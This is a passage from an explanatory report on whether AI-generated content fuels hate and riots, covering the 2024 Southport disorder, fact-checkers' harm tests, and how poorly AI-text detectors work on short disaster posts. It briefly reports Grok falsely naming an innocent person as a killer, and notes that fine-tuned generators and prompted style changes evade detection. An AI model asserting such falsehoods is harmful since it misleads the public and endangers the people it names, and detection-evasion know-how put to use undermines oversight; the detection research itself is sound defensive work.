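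Few such posts appeared before mid-2024. Their number then rose sharply, peaking in September 2024, when the railway conspiracy theory was circulating, and again in March 2025, when Ghibli-style pictures were in fashion. The timing suggests that people were using AI to illustrate whatever was popular that month.

This method is good for finding out what AI-made hate looks like. But the accounts aren't representative of Indian social media, so we can't use the count to estimate what share of hateful posts are made with AI or how often an ordinary user sees AI-made hate. The total is also small, at fewer than five posts per account over two years. Accounts chosen because they consistently posted hatred probably posted far more of it without AI.

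The figure for reach needs similar care. The report gives a total engagement of 27.3 million, but 24.5 million of that is views, nearly all of them on X. Likes, comments and shares come to about 2.8 million, or roughly 2,100 per post. Counting views also changes which platform seems to matter most:

| Platform | Posts | Engagement including views | Likes, comments and shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 509 | 24.9 million | 0.77 million |
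| Instagram | 462 | 2.32 million | 1.87 million |
| Facebook | 355 | 0.15 million | 0.14 million |

X accounts for 91% of the engagement when views are counted, but Instagram accounts for two thirds when they are excluded. Posts that sexualised Muslim women had the most engagement of any theme, at 6.7 million, but most of this must be views, since the whole collection had only 2.8 million other interactions.

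### Why views don't measure attitudes

As in Eastbrook, many people counted as viewers scroll past a post, and others may already agree with it. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 fact-checks of content known or suspected to be AI-made. They judged that more than half of the 22 items with at least a million views had little or no potential to cause specific harm. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, for example, had over 1.8 million views, but the comments were overwhelmingly sceptical.

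Eight of the 112 items made false claims about bad behaviour by Muslims or migrants, or about favourable treatment of them by the authorities. The researchers concluded that these could contribute to negative attitudes. Their method is to consider whether enough people believed a claim and had the means and motive to act on it, and whether earlier research had linked similar claims to harm. This is a sensible way for fact-checkers to decide what to check first, but it only predicts possible effects, and the researchers say that proving an effect would need further work.

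Comments are also a poor substitute for a survey, because the people who write them are rarely typical viewers. Wannenmacher points out that TikTok counts even an angry comment as interest and shows exciting videos mainly to people who react to them. A video about migrants may therefore reach a large audience of people who were already angry about migrants.

The same problem affects attempts to link online content to later events. Robinson reposted the "London in 2050" video in June, and in September up to 150,000 people joined an anti-immigration march that he led in London. Robinson's followers are the people most likely to see his posts and to march, so this sequence doesn't show that the video led people to join. As with anxiety, researchers need to compare people before and after they see a post, and compare them with similar people who don't see it.

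### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) made such a comparison in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*. They studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany, where over a million people had sought asylum in 2015 and 2016, to find out whether hostile Facebook posts made attacks more likely.

To measure when anti-refugee feeling on Facebook was high, they counted the posts that mentioned refugees on the AfD's Facebook page each week. They estimated how heavily people in each municipality used Facebook, partly from the number of local users on the AfD's page. Because that number also reflects local politics, they used a second measure, the number of local users on Nutella's German page.

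The next step was to see whether attacks increased more in places with heavy Facebook use during the weeks with many posts about refugees. Suppose that, in a quiet week, there are four attacks in a group of heavy-use towns and three in a similar group of light-use towns. In a week with many posts there are eight and five. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows the idea:

extra attacks = (8 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 2

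Müller and Schwarz used a statistical model covering thousands of municipalities and found that attacks rose more where people used Facebook more. The model compares each town with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between towns. It also subtracts the increase in towns where people used Facebook less, which removes the effect of anything that made the whole country angrier in a given week, such as a crime in the news.

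That result alone doesn't prove that Facebook was responsible, because people in towns with heavy Facebook use might respond more strongly to the same television news. So Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when local internet connections failed or Facebook had a major outage. The refugees and the television news were still there, so if television explained the pattern, the extra attacks should have continued. But the link between hostile posts and attacks largely disappeared during the outages.

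The Facebook outages are especially useful because the rest of the internet was working, which makes it less likely that some other website explains the result. But there were only a few outages. The method also doesn't show whether the posts made people hate refugees, or whether Facebook helped people who already hated them find one another and choose a target. It also doesn't show that Facebook caused most of the attacks, many of which took place in weeks and towns with little activity on the AfD's page.

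### How VKontakte spread in Russia

Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova (2019) came closer to separating persuasion from coordination in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, a study of VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social network.

VK's first users were Durov's fellow students, who invited their friends at home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore got a head start, and still had more users years later. The researchers compared them with cities that sent students a few years earlier or later, which had similar links to the university but no such head start. Simply comparing cities with many VK users and cities with few would be misleading, because residents of the first group might be younger or richer.

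More VK users led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong, as measured by votes for a nationalist party in 2003. The effect was greater for crimes committed by several people, which suggests that VK helped violent people find accomplices.

The researchers also looked for changes in attitudes, using a survey method that measures unpopular opinions without identifying who holds them. Each person receives a list of statements and reports only how many they agree with. A randomly chosen half of the participants get the same list with one more statement, about disliking other ethnic groups. If people with the shorter list report an average of 2.0 and people with the longer list 2.4, about 40% must agree with the extra statement. With this method, the researchers found that VK had made young people and people with less education more xenophobic, but not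 more willing to say so when asked directly.

The last result is in tension with the American experiment, in which apparent popularity affected what people did openly more than what they thought. Perhaps a social network of like-minded people changes private opinions slowly, while news that a whole state agrees with you changes what you are willing to do openly the same day. If so, fake crowds would be most dangerous when people believe the crowds are local and current.

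### What AI might add

Both studies show that online hostility can lead to violence under some conditions, but they predate generative AI and examined posts written by people. AI could increase the effect if it exposed people to more hostile content or made that content more persuasive.

An experiment could test persuasiveness by comparing how people feel about a group after reading a hostile message written by a person or by a text generator. Results on related topics suggest that the difference might be small. Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly's articles were about equally persuasive before and after its operators began to use AI. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Hui Bai, Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2025) had Americans read short arguments on policies such as a carbon tax, and the AI-generated arguments changed opinions about as much as arguments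 by ordinary people. But dislike of a religious or ethnic group may be harder to change than a view on carbon taxes, and neither experiment tested images, which make up most of the known AI-made hate content.

The Russian results also suggest that a fake AI-generated picture of an axe attack may do little in a city with few extremists, but more in one where several people are already looking for a reason to attack a mosque. A survey could easily miss such an effect, as it could with the ten people at the hostel in Eastbrook.

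### Does repetition harden attitudes?

Seeing one fake arrest in a supermarket may not change anyone's attitudes, but some people see one every day. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues argue that repeated false claims can gradually change attitudes towards a group, and that this can make violence more likely when something else triggers it.

The argument is partly supported by solid evidence that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. This is probably because familiar statements are easier to process. Lisa Fazio, Raunak Pillai and Deep Patel (2022) tested the effect outside the laboratory in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, by texting people trivia. Participants later found the repeated statements more believable than new ones. Other researchers have found the same effect even for highly implausible statements, such as that the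 Earth is a perfect square.

But believing a piece of trivia is different from disliking Muslims. These experiments also repeat the same statement, whereas a feed full of AI videos might convey the same message through different stories, such as an arrest, an axe attack and a boat arrival. That variety might make the message more convincing, because many separate events seem to support it, or it might weaken the effect of familiarity.

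A natural experiment with a newspaper gives more direct evidence. After The Sun published false accusations against Liverpool fans over the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster, many people in Merseyside stopped buying it. *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof, 2021) uses this boycott to study the paper's long campaign against the European Union. After the boycott began, people in Merseyside became less hostile to the EU compared with people elsewhere in England. This is good evidence that years of repetition can change political attitudes, but the finding may not apply to AI videos about migrants. The Sun was a familiar paper that its readers chose to buy, and many of them may have had no firm opinion about the EU at first, while most people who see these videos have probably formed a view already.

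Repetition can also make hatred seem normal. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Wiktor Soral, Michał Bilewicz and Mikołaj Winiewski, 2018) combined two surveys in Poland with an experiment. Participants who had read many hateful comments found hate speech less offensive afterwards and were more prejudiced against the group it targeted. The experiment measured this straight away, so it doesn't show how long the change lasts. But the finding makes the deodorant video more worrying, even though the video makes no factual claims, because someone can know that a video is fake and still get used to laughing at the people in it.

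## Has it caused or worsened riots?

The evidence so far doesn't show that AI-generated content has started a riot. The closest case is the disorder that spread through Britain in the summer of 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport. False claims about the killer probably helped draw the first crowd, and AI may have helped present some of those claims. But people were already spreading the claims without AI, and the riots had other causes too.

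A false claim can also make a riot worse without starting it, for example by drawing an angry crowd to a mosque instead of a police station, or by prolonging the disorder for another night. Most of the evidence concerns false claims in general and does not isolate the effect of AI.

### Southport, hour by hour

Police received the first reports of a knife attack on a children's dance class at about 11:47 on Monday 29 July 2024. The attacker, Axel Rudakubana, a Cardiff-born 17-year-old whose parents had come from Rwanda, killed three girls and injured ten other people. An incident like this, after which unrest begins, is called a trigger event, whatever the deeper reasons for the unrest.

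The police could say very little about the suspect. The law protected his identity because he was under 18, and contempt of court rules prevented them from mentioning his previous conviction. According to the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), Merseyside Police and prosecutors discussed publishing information about his religious background because of hate crimes against Muslims, but did not publish it. The Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) described the resulting information vacuum.

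The MPs' timeline of social media activity begins at 13:49, two hours after the attack. The false name "Ali Al-Shakati" seems to have been on X by 16:49, along with the claim that the killer was an asylum seeker. An account called Europe Invasion, known for posts against immigrants and Muslims, wrote that the suspect was "alleged to be a Muslim immigrant", according to News Sniffer's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK*. Channel3Now, a website that posed as a news outlet, published the name in an article. At 20:30 a woman posted that people could set fire to the hotels housing asylum seekers for all she cared, and a court later jailed her for stirring up racial hatred.

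The platforms' own features then promoted the name, which appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. It also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the false name, about 25 times the population of Britain. That figure is close to meaningless because it adds up the followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared. The same analysis put the number of times people saw the name at 420,000.

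On 30 July the police announced that the name was wrong. At about 19:45 that evening, roughly 27 hours after the name appeared on X, a crowd began throwing things at Southport's mosque. Rioters threw bricks and bottles at the police and set police vehicles on fire, injuring 39 officers, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology.

The next evening there was violence at a Holiday Inn in Manchester and disorder at a protest in Aldershot, in the south of England. A judge allowed the press to name Rudakubana on 1 August, so anyone who followed the news could learn that he wasn't an asylum seeker. The riots still spread to more towns over the following days. Rowe writes in *Midsummer riots report* that police leaders mobilised forces nationally on 2 August and later admitted that they should have done so sooner.

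### Where AI came in

| Step | Role of generative AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First false claims on X | None known | Weak, because short AI-written posts are hard to recognise |
| Channel3Now's article | Probably some | Moderate: it concerns how the site worked, not who wrote this article |
| Promotion by X and TikTok | None needed: ranking systems select posts but don't write them | Strong |
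| Organising in private groups | None known | Weak, because outsiders couldn't see most messages |
| Songs and pictures encouraging violence | People made them with AI | Strong on their origin, weak on their effect |

The main evidence for AI's involvement concerns Channel3Now. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found that its owners had set it up through a company that advertises AI-written content to people who want a passive income. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* says that the site used AI to repackage articles so that they looked more credible. GNET says only that the site "potentially" uses AI. None of this establishes that AI wrote the article with the false name, although the site probably used it that afternoon.

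Stockwell describes Channel3Now as the original publisher of the false information. But if the name was on X by 16:49, the site may have copied it. The rumour was also short enough for anyone to type in a few seconds, and Europe Invasion's version didn't name anyone. So the rumour would almost certainly have spread without AI, though perhaps less widely.

The article gave people something to cite that looked like a news report. Someone could have made such a page by hand in five minutes, but a person who wants income without work might never have written the hundreds of other articles that made Channel3Now look like a news site. If so, AI mattered most in the months before the attack, when it helped create the site that later published the rumour. The Independent cites an estimate of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, so many other sites could publish future rumours.

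AI's part in the songs and pictures is much clearer. Stockwell describes songs that called on British people to "hunt down" groups associated with the killer, and pictures of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. The MPs also received evidence that people had used generative AI to make ranking systems favour certain posts. The songs and pictures could have encouraged violence, but only if people saw or heard them before joining a crowd, so material that appeared after 30 July can't have brought anyone to the mosque that evening.

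### What the inquiries said about other causes

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity had "played a key part in driving the unrest and violence". It based this on four evidence sessions and more than 80 written submissions from experts, campaigners and members of the public. But the MPs had set out to study technology's role, and didn't try to compare it with the roles of poverty, policing or politics. Ravishaan Muthiah of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants said X had carried the message, as pigeons once did, and warned the MPs against blaming social media alone.

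The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, gave online content a smaller role. *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* says that the causes were complex and that the speed and volume of online content "further fuelled" the spread of the disorder. The inspectors found no conclusive evidence that any group had planned or coordinated it. Most participants lived nearby, and their ideology or political views played little part. This is hard to reconcile with Stockwell's account, in which extremist groups used the rumours to organise anti-Muslim protests. Both accounts could be partly right if extremists announced a protest and local people without firm views joined in. The inspectors interviewed more than 330 people from the police service, so the interviews are better evidence of what officers saw than of what rioters had read.

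Some causes of the riots predated the rumour. Rowe reports that the inspectorate's first review pointed to disorder at asylum seekers' hotels in 2023 and to violence in London around Armistice Day that year. The Institute of Race Relations' *In racism's echo chamber* (2026) blames politicians for divisive rhetoric about migrants, and notes that the riots took place in some of England's most deprived areas. The institute, which campaigns against racism, doesn't claim to have settled whether deprivation was a cause, but complains that the government never seriously examined the question.

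Poverty may explain where the riots happened, and the rumour may explain when they began. The towns that rioted were about as poor in June 2024 as in August, so poverty can't explain why the riots started at the end of July. The rumour can't explain why only some towns rioted, because people everywhere could read it. But the murders could explain the timing without any rumour. Three girls had been killed at a dance class, and many people were angry before they had heard anything about the killer.

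The choice of target is better evidence that the rumour mattered. Rioters in Southport targeted a mosque after a false claim that the killer was a Muslim, though nothing the police had said about the attack suggested a link to it. The attacks on hotels housing asylum seekers fit the claim that he was one, although people had already attacked such hotels in 2023. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, said that "dangerous fictions" had helped to spark the unrest, according to PoliticsHome's *More Southport style attacks without action on misinformation warns committee*. That seems right for the first riot but is less clear for the later ones, which took place after the suspect's real name had come out. Perhaps many rioters hadn't heard the correction or didn't believe it. They may also have been angry about immigration whoever the killer was, or seen real footage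 of the earlier riots and wanted to join in.

### The Liverpool parade

Ten months later, Merseyside Police faced a similar problem. After Paul Doyle drove into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in May 2025, people online speculated that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. This time the police quickly said they had arrested a "53-year-old white British man". No comparable riots followed. According to News Sniffer, researchers at the Turing Institute think the statement helped prevent unrest because it undercut attempts to exploit the incident.

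The police statement wasn't the only difference between the two incidents, although the researchers' explanation is plausible and the same force dealt with both. Three children died in Southport, whereas nobody died at the parade. Doyle was an adult, so the law on young suspects didn't prevent the police from describing him. Courts had given rioters long sentences since the previous summer, which the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, thinks "undoubtedly had a deterrent effect". The police also had good reason to expect trouble.

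Any of these differences, or several together, could explain why Liverpool stayed calm. Researchers can't separate their effects with only two cases. They would need many incidents, some where the police published a description quickly and some where they didn't, with similar numbers of victims and local tensions in both groups.

The statement's content probably mattered as well as its speed, because "white British" directly contradicted the rumour. If Merseyside Police had been free to describe Rudakubana within an hour, they could have said that he came from Cardiff and wasn't an asylum seeker, but some people would have seized on his parents' Rwandan origins. If Doyle had been an asylum seeker, an equally fast and honest statement might have brought a crowd out.

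The parade shows that speculation about an immigrant attacker is not enough to cause a riot. It provides little evidence about AI's role, because accounts seeking engagement revenue could publish such speculation with or without a text generator.

### France, where the riots came first

In the French riots of October 2026, the violence came before the fake images that President Macron complained about.

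An image can't cause a riot that began before anyone posted it. The fakes could still have drawn more people onto the streets or made a local disturbance look like a national collapse. They may have mattered more to viewers abroad, who couldn't check for themselves. But riots also create demand for pictures of riots, which gives people who make fakes for money a reason to produce more. The number of fakes would therefore rise with the number of riots even if the fakes had no effect on behaviour.

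The figures from Southport have the same problem. The 155 million impressions cover twelve days, and the first riot took place on the second day. Many of those views must have come after the violence started, from people trying to find out why it was happening. Posts containing the word "Muslim" rose by 242%, and posts about migrants roughly tripled, but both increases would be expected when rioters are attacking mosques and hotels. To find out whether the rumour brought out the first crowd, researchers need figures for the first 32 hours, preferably for people who live near Southport.

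### Fifteen crises in eighteen months

In *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a report that Stockwell co-wrote, the Turing Institute researchers identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI information threats played a part, or about one every five weeks. Southport was the first and the Bondi Beach attack was among the last. According to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026), the team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident.

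Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* includes a crisis if AI threats "played a role" in it. This loose test could cover anything from a fake that misled thousands of people to a few songs on the fringe of events. The report calls the role significant, but its title uses only "accompanied", which is the safer word. Besides fake text and pictures, the threats include networks of automated accounts and attempts to corrupt the data that developers use to train AI models.

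Most of the crises Stockwell discusses weren't riots. In the 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, for example, both sides spread AI videos of missile strikes on cities. Stockwell worries that civilians under bombardment may have found it harder to work out where they would be safe. That could get people killed, but it isn't public disorder. After the shooting of Charlie Kirk, Grok named an innocent person as the confirmed killer. Somebody might have attacked that person, but the harm Stockwell reports is that it left them "shocked".

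A list of crises that involved AI fakes can't show whether the fakes make riots more likely, because it leaves out crises without them. Suppose AI fakes circulate after 30 of 40 attacks and disasters, and riots follow three of those 30 and one of the other ten. The chance of a riot is then 10% with or without fakes, even though fakes accompanied three of the four riots.

These numbers are made up, and the real ones could support the opposite conclusion. But as AI tools become more common, fakes will appear after nearly every crisis, so a count like this will rise whether or not the fakes do any harm.

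### Full Fact's test for potential harm

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, at the University of Westminster and the fact-checking charity Full Fact, started from the fakes instead. They assessed all 112 fact-checks they could find that Full Fact had published between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026 and in which AI was a possible source. Of these, 66 were about videos and 46 about images. The sample begins five months after the Southport riots, so it contains nothing that circulated during them. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. In the other 66 cases, it thought AI likely or merely possible, or didn't say, so the sample isn't purely AI content.

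Cunliffe-Jones had developed a method for predicting harm over four years, partly by studying 250 earlier examples of false information. It has three main questions:

1. Would someone who believed the claim be substantially wrong about what happened, or wrong only about a detail?
2. Do enough people believe it to bring about a particular kind of harm?
3. Do those people have the means and a possible motive to act on it, either now or after they have seen similar claims repeatedly?

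The fact-checkers answered these questions by considering 14 points, such as audience size and whether commenters found the claim credible. Harm meant an injury that others could verify, so a false belief or a moment of fear or anger didn't count by itself.

The questions removed more than half of the cases. Seventeen were wrong only about a detail. For example, an AI picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody was fake, but the United States had detained him. Another 19 would have had no important consequences even if people had believed them, such as a picture of a sports car that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles wildfires. In 24 cases, too few people believed the claim. In the last six, the people who believed it could not have done anything that mattered. Many viewers believed an AI video of Hurricane Melissa, for example, but most of them lived outside the hurricane's path.

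112 − 17 − 19 − 24 − 6 = 46

So 46 of the 112 (41%) could cause or contribute to a specific harm. Many could contribute to more than one, and the researchers listed 78 possible consequences in all. The categories, most of which have nothing to do with riots, include financial loss from scams, damage to health, serious abuse of individuals, and lasting changes in political attitudes or in trust in the police.

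Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that only two of the 112 could trigger unrest or violence, or help people to justify it. One was the picture of men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which could make people feel under threat. The other purported to show British "vigilantes" slashing the small boats that migrants use to cross the Channel, and presented their violence as something to approve of. The researchers don't report that either picture led to violence.

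Two out of 112 is less than 2%, but like other figures from fact-checkers, it depends on what they noticed and chose to check, so it isn't an estimate of how much AI content could start a riot. Even two could be dangerous if one reaches the wrong people. According to the study, the number of believers needed to cause harm varies enormously with the type of harm. A boycott needs tens of thousands of people to hurt a large company, whereas a single gunman acted on "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a child abuse ring in the United States.

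The third question is the hardest for fact-checkers to answer from their desks. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested the method independently and found that such complex judgements could produce inconsistent results. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues addressed this by reviewing the answers against a common standard, which makes the judgements more consistent but not more accurate.

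The method also inherits the weaknesses of the earlier research it uses to link similar claims to harm. For unrest, the study relies partly on research into mob violence in India linked to WhatsApp rumours. It also cites the British riots of 2024 as an example of long-term tension followed by a trigger. Because the study assumes that false claims contributed to those riots, the method's verdicts are not independent evidence that they did.

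### What would count as causal evidence

AI content caused or worsened a riot if, without it and with everything else the same, the riot wouldn't have happened or would have been smaller. For Southport, the comparison is with a case that had the same murders, the same silence about the suspect and the same rumours on X, but no Channel3Now article and no AI songs or pictures. The rumours stay in the comparison because removing them would measure their effect as well as that of the AI content.

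Researchers cannot observe how that week would have gone without the false article, but they can compare rioters with similar people from the same streets who stayed at home. If 60% of the rioters and 58% of their neighbours had seen the article beforehand, it probably made little difference. If only 20% of the neighbours had seen it, it would look much more important. Even then, the gap might arise because people already inclined to riot follow accounts that share such articles. The comparison would be stronger if who saw the article had been random, for instance because a platform was testing two versions of its feed on randomly chosen users that day.

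The studies of hate crime during Facebook outages relied on a similar element of chance, but they covered thousands of attacks over a long period. The 2024 riots lasted little more than a week. A study of riots would therefore have to combine many trigger events, including those that led to no violence, and record for each which false claims were circulating before any violence began, separating AI-made claims from others. In Britain alone, researchers could add cases such as the disorder after the death of Henry Nowak, which The House's *The government must protect our democracy from serious information incidents* says revived the debate about online misinformation.

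Laboratory experiments could better isolate AI's contribution. Participants might read a rumour about an attack in an invented town, presented to one group as a plain post and to another as a polished AI-written news report, and then say whether they would join a protest. But saying yes on a form is weak evidence that someone would riot, and few people would. Suppose that one reader in 300 would act on the plain post, as in Eastbrook, and that the AI version doubles this to one in 150. With 3,000 participants in each group, researchers would expect about ten such people in the first group and 20 in the second. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, even though the same effect in a real town would double the number of people outside the hostel.

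For a single riot, detective work may be more useful than statistics. Investigators could use Channel3Now's records to establish whether a text generator wrote the article, and the messages of the people who called the protest to establish whether they had read it. They would need the time of each message. If an organiser forwarded the article or an AI picture on the morning of 30 July with a place and time to meet, and people who received it turned up, that would be strong evidence that the article or picture helped to bring out the crowd. Some of this evidence may already be on the phones of the people the police arrested.

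## Can AI-made falsehoods be identified while a crisis is unfolding?

In 2026, two researchers tested 15 detectors on short disaster posts and found that none could tell AI-written posts from human ones much better than chance. Longer texts are easier to trace if the model left a watermark, a hidden signal that software can check later, and some AI images carry similar marks. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a post was true, so someone who needs to know whether a reservoir is poisoned will usually learn more by testing the water than by checking whether AI wrote the post.

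### AI-made and false are different things

*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) separates who or what produced a post from whether it is accurate. People spread false rumours without AI, and AI can correctly restate an official warning. In Eastbrook, the man with a grudge might type "They've poisoned the reservoir" himself, while a worker at the hostel uses a chatbot to translate a message that a crowd is outside and someone is hurt. A filter that removed AI-written posts would delete the worker's call for help and leave the rumour online.

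AI detection might also flag accurate official messages, such as a fire service's evacuation notice. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use the chatbot Claude only to tidy up or translate a release could add an AI watermark to it.

Knowing that AI made an item is more useful for judging pictures than text. An AI-generated "photograph" of a collapsed bridge is false as evidence, even if the bridge has collapsed, because no camera recorded the scene.

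Identifying fake posts also matters to emergency services that search social media for people in trouble. During Hurricane Harvey, residents posted requests for rescue with their addresses, and researchers later built software to find such posts automatically. Zhou and Zhan worry that someone could generate many fake requests, so that a group of people appears to need help and boats are drawn away from real victims. But a filter that discards even one real request could lead to someone's death, so keeping real requests is as important as catching fake ones.

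### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is by running a language model over the finished text and calculating how probable each word was. Text generators tend to pick more probable words than people do.

Predictability alone is a poor guide, because some sentences leave little choice. Nearly everyone who writes "Barack" goes on to write "Obama". A detector called Fast-DetectGPT allows for this by comparing the words in the text with what the model would expect at each point:

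score = (observed log-probability − expected log-probability) ÷ expected spread

The software adds up these quantities over the whole text, and a high score suggests that AI wrote it. Another detector, Binoculars, uses two models. It measures how unlikely the text is according to the first model, then divides that by how unlikely the second model's predictions are according to the first. A low ratio suggests AI.

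Other detectors learn to separate human posts from AI posts by training on many labelled examples. OSM-Det, trained on social media posts, works this way. Such a detector learns whatever distinguishes the two groups in its training data, which could be post length or hashtag use. Many people ask a chatbot whether an AI wrote something instead of using a specialised tool.

All these approaches need enough text to analyze. A 15-word post offers few writing choices to measure, and a bulletin giving an earthquake's magnitude and death toll reads much the same whether a person or an AI writes it.

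### What happened on disaster posts

Zhou and Zhan started with 3,000 real posts about nine disasters, among them Hurricane Harvey and an earthquake in Mexico. The posts are old enough that modern text generators can't have written them. The researchers then made three more versions of each post with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download:

- In the proofread version, the model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation. It left 52% of the posts exactly as they were.
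- For the AI version, software reduced the post to a list of facts, and the model wrote a new post from the list. The researchers had trained it further on about 60,000 examples so that it would sound like a real social media user.
- The emotional version added a brief expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope to the AI version.

This gave 12,000 texts. Zhou and Zhan counted the original and proofread posts as human and the rest as AI. They had instructed the model to keep to the facts, so none of the AI posts was supposed to be false, and the test concerns only authorship.

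They tried Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, each with models from five families, and asked models from four of those families to judge the posts directly. They compared these 14 combinations and OSM-Det mainly by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI post higher than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The 14 combinations scored between 0.402 and 0.517, and OSM-Det scored 0.521. Twelve of the 15 scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate AI posts as more human than the human posts. Reversing their answers would hardly help, since even the lowest score, 0.402, would become only 0.598, and nobody would know in advance that a detector needed reversing.

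A detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert. Zhou and Zhan set the thresholds using a separate collection of 6,000 texts about 42 other disasters, aiming to wrongly flag no more than 5% of human-written posts.

| Detector | AUROC | AI posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen as judge, which caught the most of the 14 at this setting | 0.402 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
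| OSM-Det, original threshold | 0.521 | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| OSM-Det, new threshold | 0.521 | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| OSM-Det, retrained on disaster posts | 0.817 | 28.1% | 1.7% |

The Qwen judge flagged human posts more often than AI ones, even though a Qwen model had written the AI posts. Changing the threshold can't fix a detector like this, because its scores for human and AI posts overlap almost completely. At a looser setting, one combination flagged 99.7% of the AI posts, but it also flagged 99.8% of the human posts.

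Emotion made the AI posts harder to detect. With the model Gemma, Fast-DetectGPT caught 3.0% of the plain AI posts and 1.1% of the emotional ones. Both rates are very low, but the drop is a concern because alarming rumours are the ones people most want to catch.

### Why the good score was misleading

The retrained OSM-Det appears successful. It scored 0.817 on disasters it had not seen in training, which is a careful test. Zhou and Zhan then checked what it had learned.

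A deliberately crude classifier had no access to the posts' text. It used only seven features, including the number of words and whether a post contained a hashtag, a link or a long dash. It scored 0.784 on the original human posts and the plain AI posts, compared with 0.733 for the retrained detector.

Much of the difference between the groups came from how the researchers had prepared the data. For example, the AI model sometimes invented usernames, and when the researchers removed these, the letters "RT" (for "retweet") were left on their own. A stray "RT" appeared in 10.8% of the AI posts and practically none of the human ones. Long dashes appeared in 21.3% of the emotional posts but only 0.3% of the plain AI posts. A detector could do well by spotting these leftovers, which a real propagandist's posts would not contain.

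When the researchers removed such clues and retrained the detector, its score on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594, losing about 60% of its advantage over guessing. Its score across all four versions fell from 0.817 to 0.735. Part of the remaining signal may reflect the emotional wording that the researchers had added.

A high score on any detector benchmark may show that the detector can recognise how the dataset was built, and a buyer who sees only the score can't tell whether this is the case. Zhou and Zhan were unusually thorough in checking their own data for this problem.

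The study covers only one small generator and no commercial detectors, which may do better. In 7% of cases, the proofread human post and the AI post were identical word for word, so no detector could have labelled both correctly. This is partly a flaw in the test, but it would also happen in a real disaster, where there are few ways to report a death toll in one line.

### Fine-tuned models and human readers

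Fine-tuning, or further training, on real posts probably contributed to the poor results. Zhou and Zhan cite Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, who found that AI posts are much harder to detect when the generator has been fine-tuned on human social media posts and the detector's developers have no access to it. This is normal in a crisis, because a propagandist can download a model, train it on posts from local groups and keep the result private.

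Human readers can't reliably identify AI-written text either. In Spitale and colleagues' experiment, participants suspected human tweets of being AI-written just as often as they suspected GPT-3's, so their suspicions didn't help tell the two apart.

Some readers try to identify AI-written text by its style. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' tendency to use the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". Such habits can reveal that a long article is AI-written, but they are much less useful for judging a one-line post, and anyone can tell a model to avoid them.

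Local knowledge, such as knowing where the river runs in Lisbon, is more useful. It helps people judge whether something is true, and it works equally well on fakes made by hand.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if AI posts are rare. Suppose that 10,000 posts appear about the water in Eastbrook and that AI wrote 1% of them. The base rate, the share of all items that really belong to the category being looked for, is then 1%. A detector catches 90% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

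- Correct alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alerts: 9,900 × 0.01 = 99
- Share of alerts that are correct: 90 ÷ (90 + 99) = 48%

More than half of this hypothetical detector's alerts are about posts that people wrote, even though it is far better than any detector in CrisisFake. OSM-Det with its new threshold would give about 10 correct alerts and 663 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. About 14% of the retrained version's alerts would be correct.

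The result depends heavily on the base rate. If AI had written 15% of the posts, the imaginary detector would give 1,350 correct alerts and 85 false ones, so 94% of its alerts would be correct. It therefore makes more sense to use a detector on posts that are already suspicious for another reason, such as posts from a group of accounts created on the same day, than on every post about a flood.

This problem usually doesn't show up in tests because half of their items are AI-made, as in CrisisFake. Nobody knows what share of the text in a real crisis is AI-made.

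### A watermark made of word choices

The detectors described so far infer authorship from style. A watermark avoids this guesswork because the company that runs the text generator marks the text as the model writes it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a method that makes the model more likely to choose words from a secret list.

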